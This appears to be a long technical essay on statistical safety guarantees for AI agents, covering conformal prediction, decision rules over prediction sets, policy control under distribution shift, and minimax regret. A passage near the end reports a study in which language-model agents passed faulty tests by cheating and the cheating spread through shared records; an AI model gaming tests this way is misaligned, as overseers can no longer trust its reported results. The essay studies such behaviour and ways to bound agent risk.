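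More caution doesn't always reduce losses. If the agent asks for review too often, for example, the reviewers may start approving commands without reading them. The guarantee can then fail completely, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to B. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is only useful when the original loss already falls fairly steadily as caution increases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with one that smooths the average loss instead of each individual loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to a more general property, stability, which means that a setting chosen without seeing one case does almost as well on that case as a setting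 chosen from all of them. Steadily falling losses ensure stability, but procedures without such losses may also be stable.

### When coverage fails a whole group

Suppose 90% of the agent's commands are routine and 10% touch a home directory. A predictor whose sets are right for every routine command and wrong for every home-directory command has exactly 90% coverage, so it satisfies the guarantee even though it is useless for the dangerous commands.

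Marginal coverage is averaged over all cases, while conditional coverage holds for each particular input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are never right for patients under 25 but are right for older patients more than 95% of the time, so that average coverage is still 95%. A young patient would want conditional coverage, and so would anyone about to approve a command.

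No useful method can guarantee coverage of 1 − α at each input for every distribution. Vovk proves this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input has positive probability. If the outcome is a number, then at almost every input the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. If the outcome comes from a list, every item on the list must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With the monitor's four outcomes and α = 0.1, the sets would contain at least 3.6 outcomes on average. The engineer could do as well without a monitor by including each outcome at random 90% of the time.

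This is because the data contain almost no information about any single input. A region around that input can be so small that the calibration cases almost certainly miss it. Two worlds can differ completely inside this region and nowhere else, and the engineer's data would look the same in both. A method that has to be right in every such world must allow for any outcome in that region. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

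Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, in which coverage must be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. Running ordinary conformal prediction with a miss rate of αδ meets this requirement. Misses then affect at most αδ of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group of share δ, they affect at most α of that group. For example, an engineer who wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population would aim for 99.5% overall. This makes the prediction sets much larger, but they prove that when inputs are continuous, essentially no method can meet the requirement with smaller sets.

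### Choosing the groups in advance

If the engineer names the groups beforehand, she can divide the calibration set by group and compute a separate threshold for each. Vovk shows that coverage then holds within every group. Home-directory commands would get their own threshold, which requires at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. The guarantee covers only the groups she named.

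She can also group commands by their true outcome. The method would then guarantee that at least 90% of the commands that destroy data get a set containing "permanent data loss". This is close to what the company wants, but it has to be calibrated on past commands that destroyed data. With fewer than nine of them, the method puts "permanent data loss" in every set, which is safe but means the warning no longer separates dangerous commands from harmless ones.

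Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues give a method for any chosen collection of groups, such as all sets of patients similar to some given patient. Whether its prediction sets are useful depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. The method works well when this number is small compared with δ times the number of data points. The engineer can do no better than the αδ method when there are n data points and the VC dimension is about 2n or more. For example, if similarity means lying in a ball around some point and inputs have 199 features, 99 data points are too few to improve on the αδ method. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another option, which replaces groups with weightings of the inputs and requires the miss rate to average out correctly under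 each weighting.

### Acting on the worst outcome in the set

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask how someone should act if they know only that the prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Their answer is the max-min rule, which is to choose the action whose lowest utility across the outcomes in the set is highest.

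They apply it to chest X-rays, with these utilities:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set is "normal or COVID-19", the four actions have worst-case utilities of 0, 2, 2 and 4. The 4 is for ordering more tests, so the doctor should do that. A doctor who trusted a forecast of 60% normal and 40% COVID-19 would instead compare expected utilities, which are 6.0 for taking no action and 5.6 for testing, and would send the patient home.

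Kiyani and colleagues assume a cautious decision maker who wants a certificate for each case, meaning a utility that the chosen action will reach with probability at least 1 − α over all cases. The decision maker also wants these certificates to be as high as possible on average. In finance, the corresponding criterion is called value at risk.

The theorem holds for α below one half. Whatever action the decision maker picks, the outcome that always occurs may be the one in the set that is worst for that action. This meets the coverage requirement because the set always contains the true outcome, so no rule can guarantee more than the max-min value. The max-min action guarantees that value with probability at least 1 − α, because the outcome lies in the set with at least that probability and the action's utility is never lower there. The proof focuses on the least favorable input, so it shows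 that no rule has a better guarantee, but other rules may match it.

A second theorem shows that a cautious decision maker of this kind loses nothing by working from a set of outcomes, provided it is the right set. The argument starts from the best possible policy and its certificates, computed with full knowledge of the probabilities. For each case, the outcomes under which the policy's action meets its certificate form a set. These sets have the required coverage, and applying max-min to them gives certificates at least as high as the original ones. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derive the same result for a single input.

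Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, is designed to build that set from an imperfect model. It divides a fixed total of coverage among cases. For each case and each coverage level t, it uses the model's probabilities to find the highest utility θ that any action reaches with probability t, along with the action that reaches it. Raising t lowers θ. A single number β sets the weight on coverage, and each case gets the level t that maximizes θ + βt. The set consists of the outcomes under which the chosen action reaches θ.

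The last step is to calibrate β. For each possible outcome of the new case, the algorithm treats that outcome as the true one and finds the smallest β at which the sets cover at least 1 − α of the n + 1 cases. It keeps the outcome if the new case's set at that β contains it. Exchangeability guarantees coverage even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

In the X-ray experiment, a doctor who maximized expected utility under the model's calibrated forecasts would have taken no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. With α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task with α = 0.05, it recommended 75% fewer films that users rated one or two stars and lowered average utility by 15%. These large safety gains depend on a utility table that Kiyani and colleagues drew up with AI assistance.

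My company example suggests a reason for caution, however.

 

The guarantee is marginal, so the algorithm provides less coverage where protection would reduce utility more. If checking home-directory commands greatly reduces utility, those commands may get little coverage.

A company may also want the guarantee to hold for deletions on their own, not just on average over deletions and harmless edits. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each action. Under this requirement, a policy that doesn't use prediction sets can sometimes do better than any policy that does. When the action affects the outcome, calibration also has to match the policy, so *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates on logged cases where the past action is the one the new policy would choose.

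### What people do with a prediction set

A program can follow the max-min rule exactly, but in many companies a person will look at the prediction set and decide. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is unclear what this person should do. With calibrated probabilities, they could choose the action with the best expected result. A prediction set doesn't rank its members, so someone who cares about average results has no single best way to use it.

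Suppose two operators see the 95% set "no damage or permanent data loss". One might treat the two outcomes as equally likely and put the chance of permanent loss at 50%. The other might know from experience that 98% of commands do no damage and 1% destroy data, and rescale those figures so that the two outcomes add up to 100%, which puts the chance of loss at about 1%. The same set could then lead them to opposite decisions. Hullman and colleagues describe both strategies, along with several others.

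In one study, some people labeling images chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the prediction set, while others used the set to narrow down the options before looking closely. Clinicians in another study said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous. In a further experiment, people were more accurate when they had to choose a label from the set.

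A deeper problem is that companies keep people involved partly because people have information the model lacks. If an operator knows that last night's backup failed, a coverage figure based only on the monitor's inputs is the wrong one for this decision. Hullman and colleagues also find that some published work calls conformal sets "personalized" or "individualized", which confuses marginal with conditional coverage. They do accept that max-min may be reasonable in fields such as medicine, where people want to be cautious.

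### A rare but very large loss

Suppose the agent is about to delete an old folder, and the 95% prediction set contains only "the files are duplicates". Deleting the folder has a loss of 0 if the files are duplicates, but 1,000 if it holds the only copy of the accounts. Archiving the folder first has a loss of 1 in either case. An agent using the max-min rule compares losses only within the prediction set, where the loss is 0 for deleting and 1 for archiving, so it deletes the folder.

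If the set is wrong 5% of the time and each miss causes a loss of 1,000, the average loss from deleting is 50. If each miss caused a loss of a million, the average would be 50,000, and the rule would still delete. Coverage limits only how often the set misses, not the size of the loss.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace value at risk with expected loss. They assume that the world can be any in which the set has its stated coverage, and find the largest expected loss that each action could have. The worst world puts probability 1 − α on the worst outcome inside the set and α on the worst outcome outside it, if that one is worse. The largest expected loss is therefore

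> worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

or just the worst loss inside if nothing outside is worse. The best action is the one that minimizes this quantity. For the folder, it is 50 for deleting and 1 for archiving, so the agent should archive. Deleting is as good as archiving only when α falls to 0.1%, which takes at least 999 calibration cases.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with their own algorithm, which builds sets for this rule. With losses based on the original utilities, it made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. They then multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten. As α grew, the losses of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply, while the new algorithm stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. This is because, given the loss table, max-min takes no action when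 the set contains only "normal", whatever α is, while the new rule switches to additional testing once α exceeds 6%. In a toy driving task built from road images, the average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration began to rise at an α of about 3%.

Wang and Dobriban derive the expected-loss rule for sets with conditional coverage, which no useful method can guarantee in general, but then apply it to sets with marginal coverage. If the sets are wrong for exactly the 5% of commands that touch a home directory, each such deletion has an expected loss of 1,000, not 50. The rule still favors archiving in this example, but it could favor deletion if the possible loss were smaller.

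Another option is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. If the set is wrong 5% of the time, this average at α = 5% is 1,000 for deleting the folder and 1 for archiving it. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) shows that this criterion also leads to a rule based on a set. The rule minimizes the average loss outside the set, whereas max-min minimizes the largest loss inside it.

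The company could also skip prediction sets and use conformal risk control to bound the expected loss directly. The engineer first has to state the largest possible loss, B. If B is 1,000 and none of 10,000 calibration commands caused a loss, the bound is about 0.1 per command. Over a year of 10,000 commands this comes to 1,000, or one lost set of accounts. Lowering the yearly bound to 10 takes a million calibration commands without a loss. That is a third of what the zero-failure bound needed for a 1% yearly risk, because risk control bounds an average and doesn't provide 95% confidence. If B is 100,000, the same yearly bound of 10 takes 100 million such commands.

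## Guarantees for agents whose actions change the data

Conformal guarantees require that the commands an agent will run be exchangeable with those in the calibration record. An agent can break this condition just by changing its behavior.

Suppose the company's current agent is cautious. Bulk cleanups make up 1% of its commands and ordinary edits the other 99%. A bulk cleanup causes an outage one time in ten and an edit never does, so the agent's outage rate is 0.1%. The company then trains a new version to free up disk space faster, and bulk cleanups rise to 40% of its commands, which raises the outage rate to 4%. The servers and the risk of each cleanup haven't changed, but an estimate based on the old record is too low by a factor of 40.

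Choosing actions by their predicted results can also make errors more common among the chosen actions than among all the actions considered. Suppose the monitor's prediction sets are wrong for 5 of every 100 commands the agent considers. If the agent picks the fastest command whose set contains only "no damage", and the dangerous shortcuts are the fastest, it may pick one of those five every time. This is a case of the optimizer's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high, even when the estimates are right on average.

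Collecting new data doesn't solve the problem, because the new data change the thresholds, which change the agent's choices, which change the data again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In their example, records of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with records collected once the car accelerates.

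### Errors that add up over a task

Even without feedback, errors accumulate when a task has many steps. If an agent relies on a 95% prediction set at each of 100 steps and the misses are independent, the chance that all 100 sets contain the true value is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The union bound also covers dependent misses. Splitting a total miss probability of 5% evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step, and a finite threshold at that level requires at least 1,999 calibration cases. If each step has its own threshold, those cases have to come from 1,999 separate tasks, or 199,900 steps in all. The engineer can't simply pool the steps of a few long tasks, because steps within a task depend on one another.

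She can do much better by giving each past task a single score, such as its largest prediction error across all steps. A threshold calibrated on these scores covers the whole task at once. For 95% coverage she needs only 19 past tasks, or 1,900 steps. The steps within a task can depend on one another in any way, since only the tasks have to be exchangeable. If she also wants 95% confidence that the threshold from her particular calibration set achieves that coverage, she needs 59 independent tasks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

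One bad step sets the whole-task score, so the prediction sets may be too wide at the easy steps. Whole-task scores help with compounding, but they don't help with feedback because the past tasks still come from the old policy.

### Reweighting old data for a new policy

The old agent's record can still be useful for judging the new one. Write x for the context, meaning what the agent sees before it acts, and a for its action. Let π₀(a | x) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in context x, and π(a | x) the same for the new policy. If contexts arise with probability p(x), the new policy's average loss is the sum of p(x) × π(a | x) × loss(x, a) over all contexts and actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) gives

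> average loss under π = average under π₀ of [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × loss(x, a).

The engineer can therefore estimate the new policy's loss by importance weighting, which means weighting each old observation by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of taking the action. She doesn't need a model of the servers, because the contexts and the results of each action have the same probabilities under both policies. The policies differ only in how likely they are to take each action, and for many AI agents she can compute those probabilities exactly.

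In the example, a cleanup has a weight of 0.40/0.01 = 40 and an edit has a weight of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. Weighting the old outage rate of 0.1% by 40 gives 4%, the new agent's true rate. But 1,000 old commands contain only about ten cleanups, so one more or one fewer outage changes the estimate by four percentage points. For a task with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the task's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

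In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used this kind of estimate to build a safety test called high-confidence policy improvement. It uses concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, to bound a new policy's performance with high probability. Large weights make the bound loose. With 10,000 old commands and 95% confidence, weights of up to 40 raise Hoeffding's margin from 0.012 to 0.49. Thomas and other co-authors later generalized the approach to "Seldonian" algorithms, which let a user set a limit such as "at most a 5% chance of harm" and return a solution only when enough evidence shows that it meets the limit.

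Conformal prediction can use the same weights. When the policy has changed, each of the n + 1 cases has a chance of being the new one that is proportional to its weight, rather than an equal chance. The engineer raises the threshold until the calibration cases at or below it carry a share 1 − α of the total weight, including the new case's weight. If the new command is a cleanup with weight 40 and the 1,000 calibration commands have a total weight of 1,000, the new command carries 3.8% of the total. To guarantee a miss rate below 3.8%, the set must then contain every outcome. Without weights, the limit is 0.1%.

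Tibshirani and co-authors introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019 for inputs whose distribution changes in a known way. In 2022 Fannjiang and co-authors extended it to a single round of feedback, in which a model trained on the data chooses the next inputs, and later work covered many rounds. These methods give valid prediction sets for a policy fixed in advance. Using the sets to choose the policy makes it depend on the calibration data in a way the weights don't account for, so the guarantee no longer holds.

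### Conformal Policy Control

At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Prinster and colleagues presented a method for choosing the policy. It starts from a safe reference policy π₀, whose true average loss is known to be at most the tolerated level α. The company runs π₀, records the losses, and then trains a new policy by any method.

The method blends the two by limiting the ratio of their probabilities. For a chosen number β, the blended policy's probability for each action is proportional to

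> the smaller of π(a | x) and β × π₀(a | x).

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. To act, the agent can draw a command from the new policy and accept it with probability β × π₀/π, or always accept it if that value exceeds one. If it rejects the command, it draws again. With β = 6, the company's agent would accept every edit it proposes but only 15% of the cleanups, and about 9% of the commands it runs would be cleanups.

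The engineer finds β by starting from the smallest value and working up. At each value she gives every recorded command a weight wᵢ, the ratio of the blended policy's probability to that of the policy that produced the data. She then checks whether

> (sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × B) / (sum of wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α.

Here w_max is the largest weight the next command could have. B stands in for the next command's unknown loss, as in conformal risk control. She stops at the first β that fails and uses the last one that passed.

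The engineer searches from the safe end and accepts a β only if every smaller one on her list also passed. Standard conformal risk control relies on losses that never rise as the system becomes more cautious, but a blended policy's risk can go up and down as β grows. If she started from the aggressive end and took the first β that passed, she might choose one whose estimated risk was low by chance.

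If the company tolerates a 1% outage rate, then with perfect knowledge it could let cleanups make up 10% of commands. Suppose its record holds 1,000 commands, including ten cleanups, one of which caused an outage. The search then stops at a β of about 3.2, and cleanups make up 5% of commands. With 10,000 commands in the same proportions, β rises to about 6 and the share of cleanups rises to 9%.

The theorem states that the blended policy's expected loss is at most

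> α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

The last term is needed because β depends on the calibration data. The proof compares the chosen β with an ideal β computed from all the cases, including the new one. ε measures the stability of β as its average relative change when a different case is left out of the calibration data. Clipping the ratio keeps the effect of such a change small, since raising β by 1% changes any action's probability by a factor of at most 1.01.

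The stability term can still be large when losses are rare. In the record of 1,000 commands, replacing the one outage with a harmless cleanup would raise β from 3.2 to 6.7. With α = 1% and B = 1, an ε of 1% nearly doubles the bound, to 1.99%.

### Three experiments

Prinster and colleagues first tested only the upward search, on a problem with an ordinary threshold and no change of policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had answered medical questions, and the method removed claims in which the model had low confidence. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false, which can rise or fall as the threshold goes up. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the method met all 20 targets tested, which ranged from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims, and often many more, than either *Learn then Test* or conformal risk control with losses adjusted so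 that they never rise with caution. The theorem for this version assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, but the false share jumps whenever a claim is removed. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, though the results are evidence that the method works in practice.

The second experiment used the full method. A learner chose which records to label next from data on robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending, favoring records it was uncertain about. The researchers made unusual records more likely to be off limits, so this preference made violations more likely. The controlled learner started with 48 records and chose ten more. It kept its violation rate at the 20% target while its prediction error fell, and in some cases its final error was lower than the uncontrolled learner's.

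In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design. Some sequences were infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce. Over 20 rounds of training without control, the infeasible share rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control limited this share, and with tolerances above 60% the controlled model did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

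The two experiments with the full method show that it can hold risk near a chosen level while an agent learns. But a tolerance of 20% or 60% makes sense only when the worst result of a failure is a wasted trial. For rare disasters, the method has the same shortage of data as the other bounds. Even if the safe policy's record contains no losses, the estimate is still w_max × B / (sum of wᵢ + w_max). With B = 1 and weights of up to 10, the company needs about 10 million recorded commands to bring this estimate down to one in a million.

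### Conditions on the guarantee

The company also needs a safe policy to start from. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing policy works if its risk is at most α, and that a user who knows little can choose a loose α. But if α is strict, someone must show that the reference policy meets it, which again takes about 3 million clean trials for an α of one in a million. An agent that asks a person before every command might qualify more easily, but only if the person reliably catches the dangerous ones.

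Contexts must keep the same distribution, but outside events or the agent's own actions can change it. For example, if the agent's cleanup removes files that later tasks need, the contexts of those tasks depend on the policy, and the cancellation behind importance weighting no longer works. The engineer could treat a whole task as one action, but then its weight is the product of the ratios for its steps, which can become enormous.

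The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are simple ratios when all the data come from one earlier policy. After several rounds of updates, they require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived, and 20 cases can arrive in more than two billion billion orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate w_max from a sample of possible actions, and the sample could miss the action with the largest weight.

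Finally, the method controls risk only on average over contexts and calibration sets, so nearly all of the risk could come from one kind of command, as with marginal coverage. High-confidence policy improvement offers more protection against an unlucky calibration set, but it can only accept or reject a policy. Conformal Policy Control can take a policy that would fail such a test and restrain it until its average risk is acceptable.

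### When other agents react

Importance weighting works if the engineer knows how her own agent's behavior has changed, but she usually doesn't know how people or other machines will respond to the change. For instance, a car that keeps more distance may encourage pedestrians to cross.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit on the response. The car follows one plan for a whole episode and keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. After many runs, the engineer calculates the radius q that would have covered the pedestrian's largest deviation in, say, 90% of them. The next radius has to cover q plus any extra deviation that the new plan could provoke. Let κ be the most that the pedestrian's path can shift for each meter by which the radius changes. When the radius shrinks from r, the smallest safe new value is

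> (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

If the current radius is 2 meters, q is 1 meter and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 meters. Reducing the radius directly to 1 meter would ignore the pedestrian's reaction. If the first radius is safe and κ is a valid upper limit below one, each update keeps the stated coverage, with a chosen probability over the calibration runs.

In a simulation with 1,000 runs per episode, this method kept coverage at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. Recalibrating without the allowance for the pedestrian's reaction made coverage fall almost to zero in the early episodes. Calibrating only once also led to coverage near zero. A second simulation, with five other drones, was a weaker test because those drones had learned to avoid collisions, so no method caused any. In that simulation, the radius shrank from 8 meters to about 1.

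Each calibration had a 5% chance of failing. That is acceptable for any one episode, but over 20 episodes the union bound adds up to 100%, so it gives no assurance that every episode was safe. Limiting the total to 5% would require a failure chance of 0.25% per calibration. Another weak point is κ, which the engineer can derive from known equations of motion or estimate from data, but nobody has such equations for people.

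Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, assume instead that each round of recalibration changes behavior less than the one before, so that the process settles, and their guarantee applies only after it has. They start with no safety margin, which is acceptable in simulation but not on a road. With two simulated vehicles and 200 test runs, 43% of runs without a margin ended in a collision. Calibrating once eliminated collisions but made the vehicle so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and it reached its goal in 90.5% of runs. Repeated calibration raised the success rate to 96.5%, with collisions in 0.5% of runs.

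With three vehicles, calibrating once had the opposite effect. The true positions fell outside the predicted regions 40% of the time, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11%, and retraining the predictor in each round reduced it to 7%. But when Binny and Dixit ran the version without retraining for longer, its prediction regions began to change again, so the assumption that the process settles may fail even in a simple simulation.

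### Agents that depend on one another

Teams of robots or software agents cast doubt on another assumption, that each agent's result is separate evidence. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply whole-task scores to teams. They give each type of robot one score per mission, based on the errors of all robots of that type. The robots can influence one another in any way during a mission, but the missions must be independent. An allowance for reactions, like the one for the pedestrian, extends the guarantee to each new safety margin.

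In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together. Their controllers needed margins for the gap between the commanded force and the force the drones produced. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins covered this gap for every light drone in 99.9% of missions and for every heavy drone in 96.1%, against a target of 90%. The excess suggests that the margins were larger than necessary, which is common when a method allows for the worst reaction.

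Language-model agents can influence one another just by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

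The models' weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every case, so importance weighting would give each action a weight of one and fail to detect the change in context, which other agents had written. A company that tests its agent alone and then deploys it in a team gets no guarantee from those tests, however many it runs.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Warnings helped more. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't measure how often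 such outbreaks start in real deployments.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Because agents in the same network influence one another, an engineer has only 12 independent trials on the second problem, even if she ignores differences in how the networks were set up. Since none of the 12 networks had any cheating, the zero-failure bound limits the share of networks with any cheating to 22%, with 95% confidence. Counting each agent as an independent trial would wrongly limit the share of agents that cheat to about 0.1%.

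## Regret bounds against arbitrary sequences

Every guarantee so far depends on something staying fixed, such as the odds in each trial or the mix of contexts an agent meets. Some regret bounds instead hold for any sequence of events, even one designed by an opponent, because they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as a stated comparator.

The word "regret" has two meanings in this field, and both are easy to confuse with minimax loss, a rule for choosing without a prior that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950. Minimax loss picks the option whose largest loss across all possible worlds is smallest. Economists who count welfare instead of loss call it maximin, and the max-min rule for prediction sets is the same rule restricted to the worlds in the set. Leonard Savage's minimax regret, from 1951, applies Wald's rule after subtracting from each loss the smallest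 loss that any option could achieve in that world. Both rules cover a single decision. In online learning, where an agent decides repeatedly, regret is the agent's total loss minus that of the best comparator in hindsight.

### A world in which every option fails

Suppose the company's agent has to make room on a nearly full disk. It can delete an old folder or archive it, with these losses:

| Option | Folder is a duplicate | Folder is the only copy | Storage fails tonight |
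|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 100 | 180 | 5,000 |
| Archive | 110 | 110 | 5,000 |

If the storage can't fail, the largest possible loss is 180 for deleting the folder and 110 for archiving it, so the minimax-loss choice is to archive. Once the third world is possible, both options have a largest loss of 5,000 and are tied under the rule. If deleting saved one unit in that world, it would become the minimax-loss choice, whatever the other columns contained.

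A commenter on Steinhardt's 2012 essay *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* argued that in at least one possible world, an unfriendly AI wins whatever anyone does. That world sets the worst case, so an agent that minimizes its worst-case loss has no reason to try in the worlds where people could survive. Steinhardt agreed, and thought there might be a way around the problem without a prior, but that a working AI would most likely need some Bayesian ideas.

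The problem also comes up in ordinary statistics. Suppose a planner runs a trial of two treatments and knows nothing about them beforehand. In the worst case, both treatments always fail and the data make no difference. Minimax loss therefore gives the planner no reason to look at the trial results, as the economist Charles Manski notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" for this reason.

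One could leave the hopeless worlds out. John Milnor gave axioms for minimax loss in 1954, and Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that ignoring some worlds is consistent with those axioms if the payoffs there are always lower than in all the remaining worlds. The third column of the table meets this condition.

### What minimax regret does instead

Minimax regret doesn't require excluding any scenario. If the storage fails tonight, both options lose 5,000, the smallest possible loss, so both have zero regret. Deleting has a regret of 70 if the folder is the only copy, and archiving has a regret of 10 if it is a duplicate. Archiving is therefore the minimax-regret choice because its maximum regret is smaller, and a one-unit difference between the options' losses in a storage failure wouldn't change that.

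*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes maximum regret as a measure of how much not knowing the true world degrades a decision. Minimax regret can be less cautious than minimax loss. Suppose treatment A cures between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment B cures between 30% and 90%. Minimax loss picks A because its worst case, 50%, is better than B's, 30%. But A's cure rate could be up to 40 percentage points below B's, while B's could be at most 30 points below A's, so minimax regret picks B. If the planner can divide the patients between the treatments, Manski's formula assigns 40/(40 + 30), or about 57%, of them to B, which lowers the maximum regret to about 17 points.

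Far-fetched worlds still count as much as plausible ones if the choice affects the outcome there. If the designer includes a world where archiving a folder destroys the company, that world determines the decision.

### Adding an option nobody takes

The agent now gets a third option, wiping the whole disk, which has a loss of 0 if the folder is a duplicate, 1,000 if it is the only copy, and 5,000 if the storage fails. Because the best loss in the first world is now 0, the regrets there rise to 100 for deleting and 110 for archiving. The largest regrets are then 100 for deleting, 110 for archiving and 890 for wiping. The agent rejects the new option but switches from archiving the folder to deleting it.

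Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. A person who can add to an agent's list of options could therefore steer the agent toward deletion without making deletion any better.

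Wiping the disk changes the choice only because it would be the best option if the folder were a duplicate. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding a dominated option, which is never better than some existing option and sometimes worse, can't affect the choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a related condition, about options that are never strictly best, as one of its axioms for minimax regret.

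In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski replies that breaking an axiom matters only if it lowers welfare, and he points out that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. This answers the charge of irrationality well but is a weaker answer to the worry about steering, because deleting the folder isn't dominated either.

### Training agents with minimax regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses Savage's rule to train agents. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In one task, a mouse has to find cheese in a 13-by-13 maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

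Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but a fraction α of training mazes, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner has an average score at most α below the best possible. A training method that accepts any policy within ε of the best average score may therefore accept this policy whenever α is at most ε.

In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. The mouse can see the whole maze, so an ideal policy has zero regret in every maze. Any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, so its average regret over any later mix of mazes is also at most ε.

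The experiments used three maze tasks, with α between 0.001% and 10%. Ordinary training on random mazes taught the intended goal only when α reached about 10% in two tasks and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods stored mazes where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on those. In the corner task, they all worked at 1%. The best version also made altered copies of stored mazes and used the true best score for each maze. It worked in all three tasks at every positive α tested.

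In practice nobody knows the true best score, so the methods estimate it from the agent's best past attempt. This failed badly in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. When chests were rare, the mouse seldom got a high score by chance, so the methods underestimated its regret. With this estimate, the method that altered mazes did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized the agent's score instead of maximizing its regret. It quickly filled its store with mazes where the agents scored zero. The agents then failed even in ordinary mazes, probably because they never received a reward to learn from. Random walls sometimes make the cheese unreachable, as in the hopeless world described earlier. Regret-based adversaries soon discarded such mazes in the task the researchers checked.

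The theorem covers only mazes that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes. When the cheese was in its usual place in every training maze, the methods succeeded only if their changes to the mazes could move it.

### The Hedge algorithm

Savage's comparator is the best option in the true world. In a repeated problem, the equivalent would be an agent that makes the best choice in every round, which no learner can match. If a coin toss decides which of two commands fails each time, the learner fails half the time and the ideal agent never does. Online learning uses a weaker comparator, the best of N fixed advisers, each of which can be any policy.

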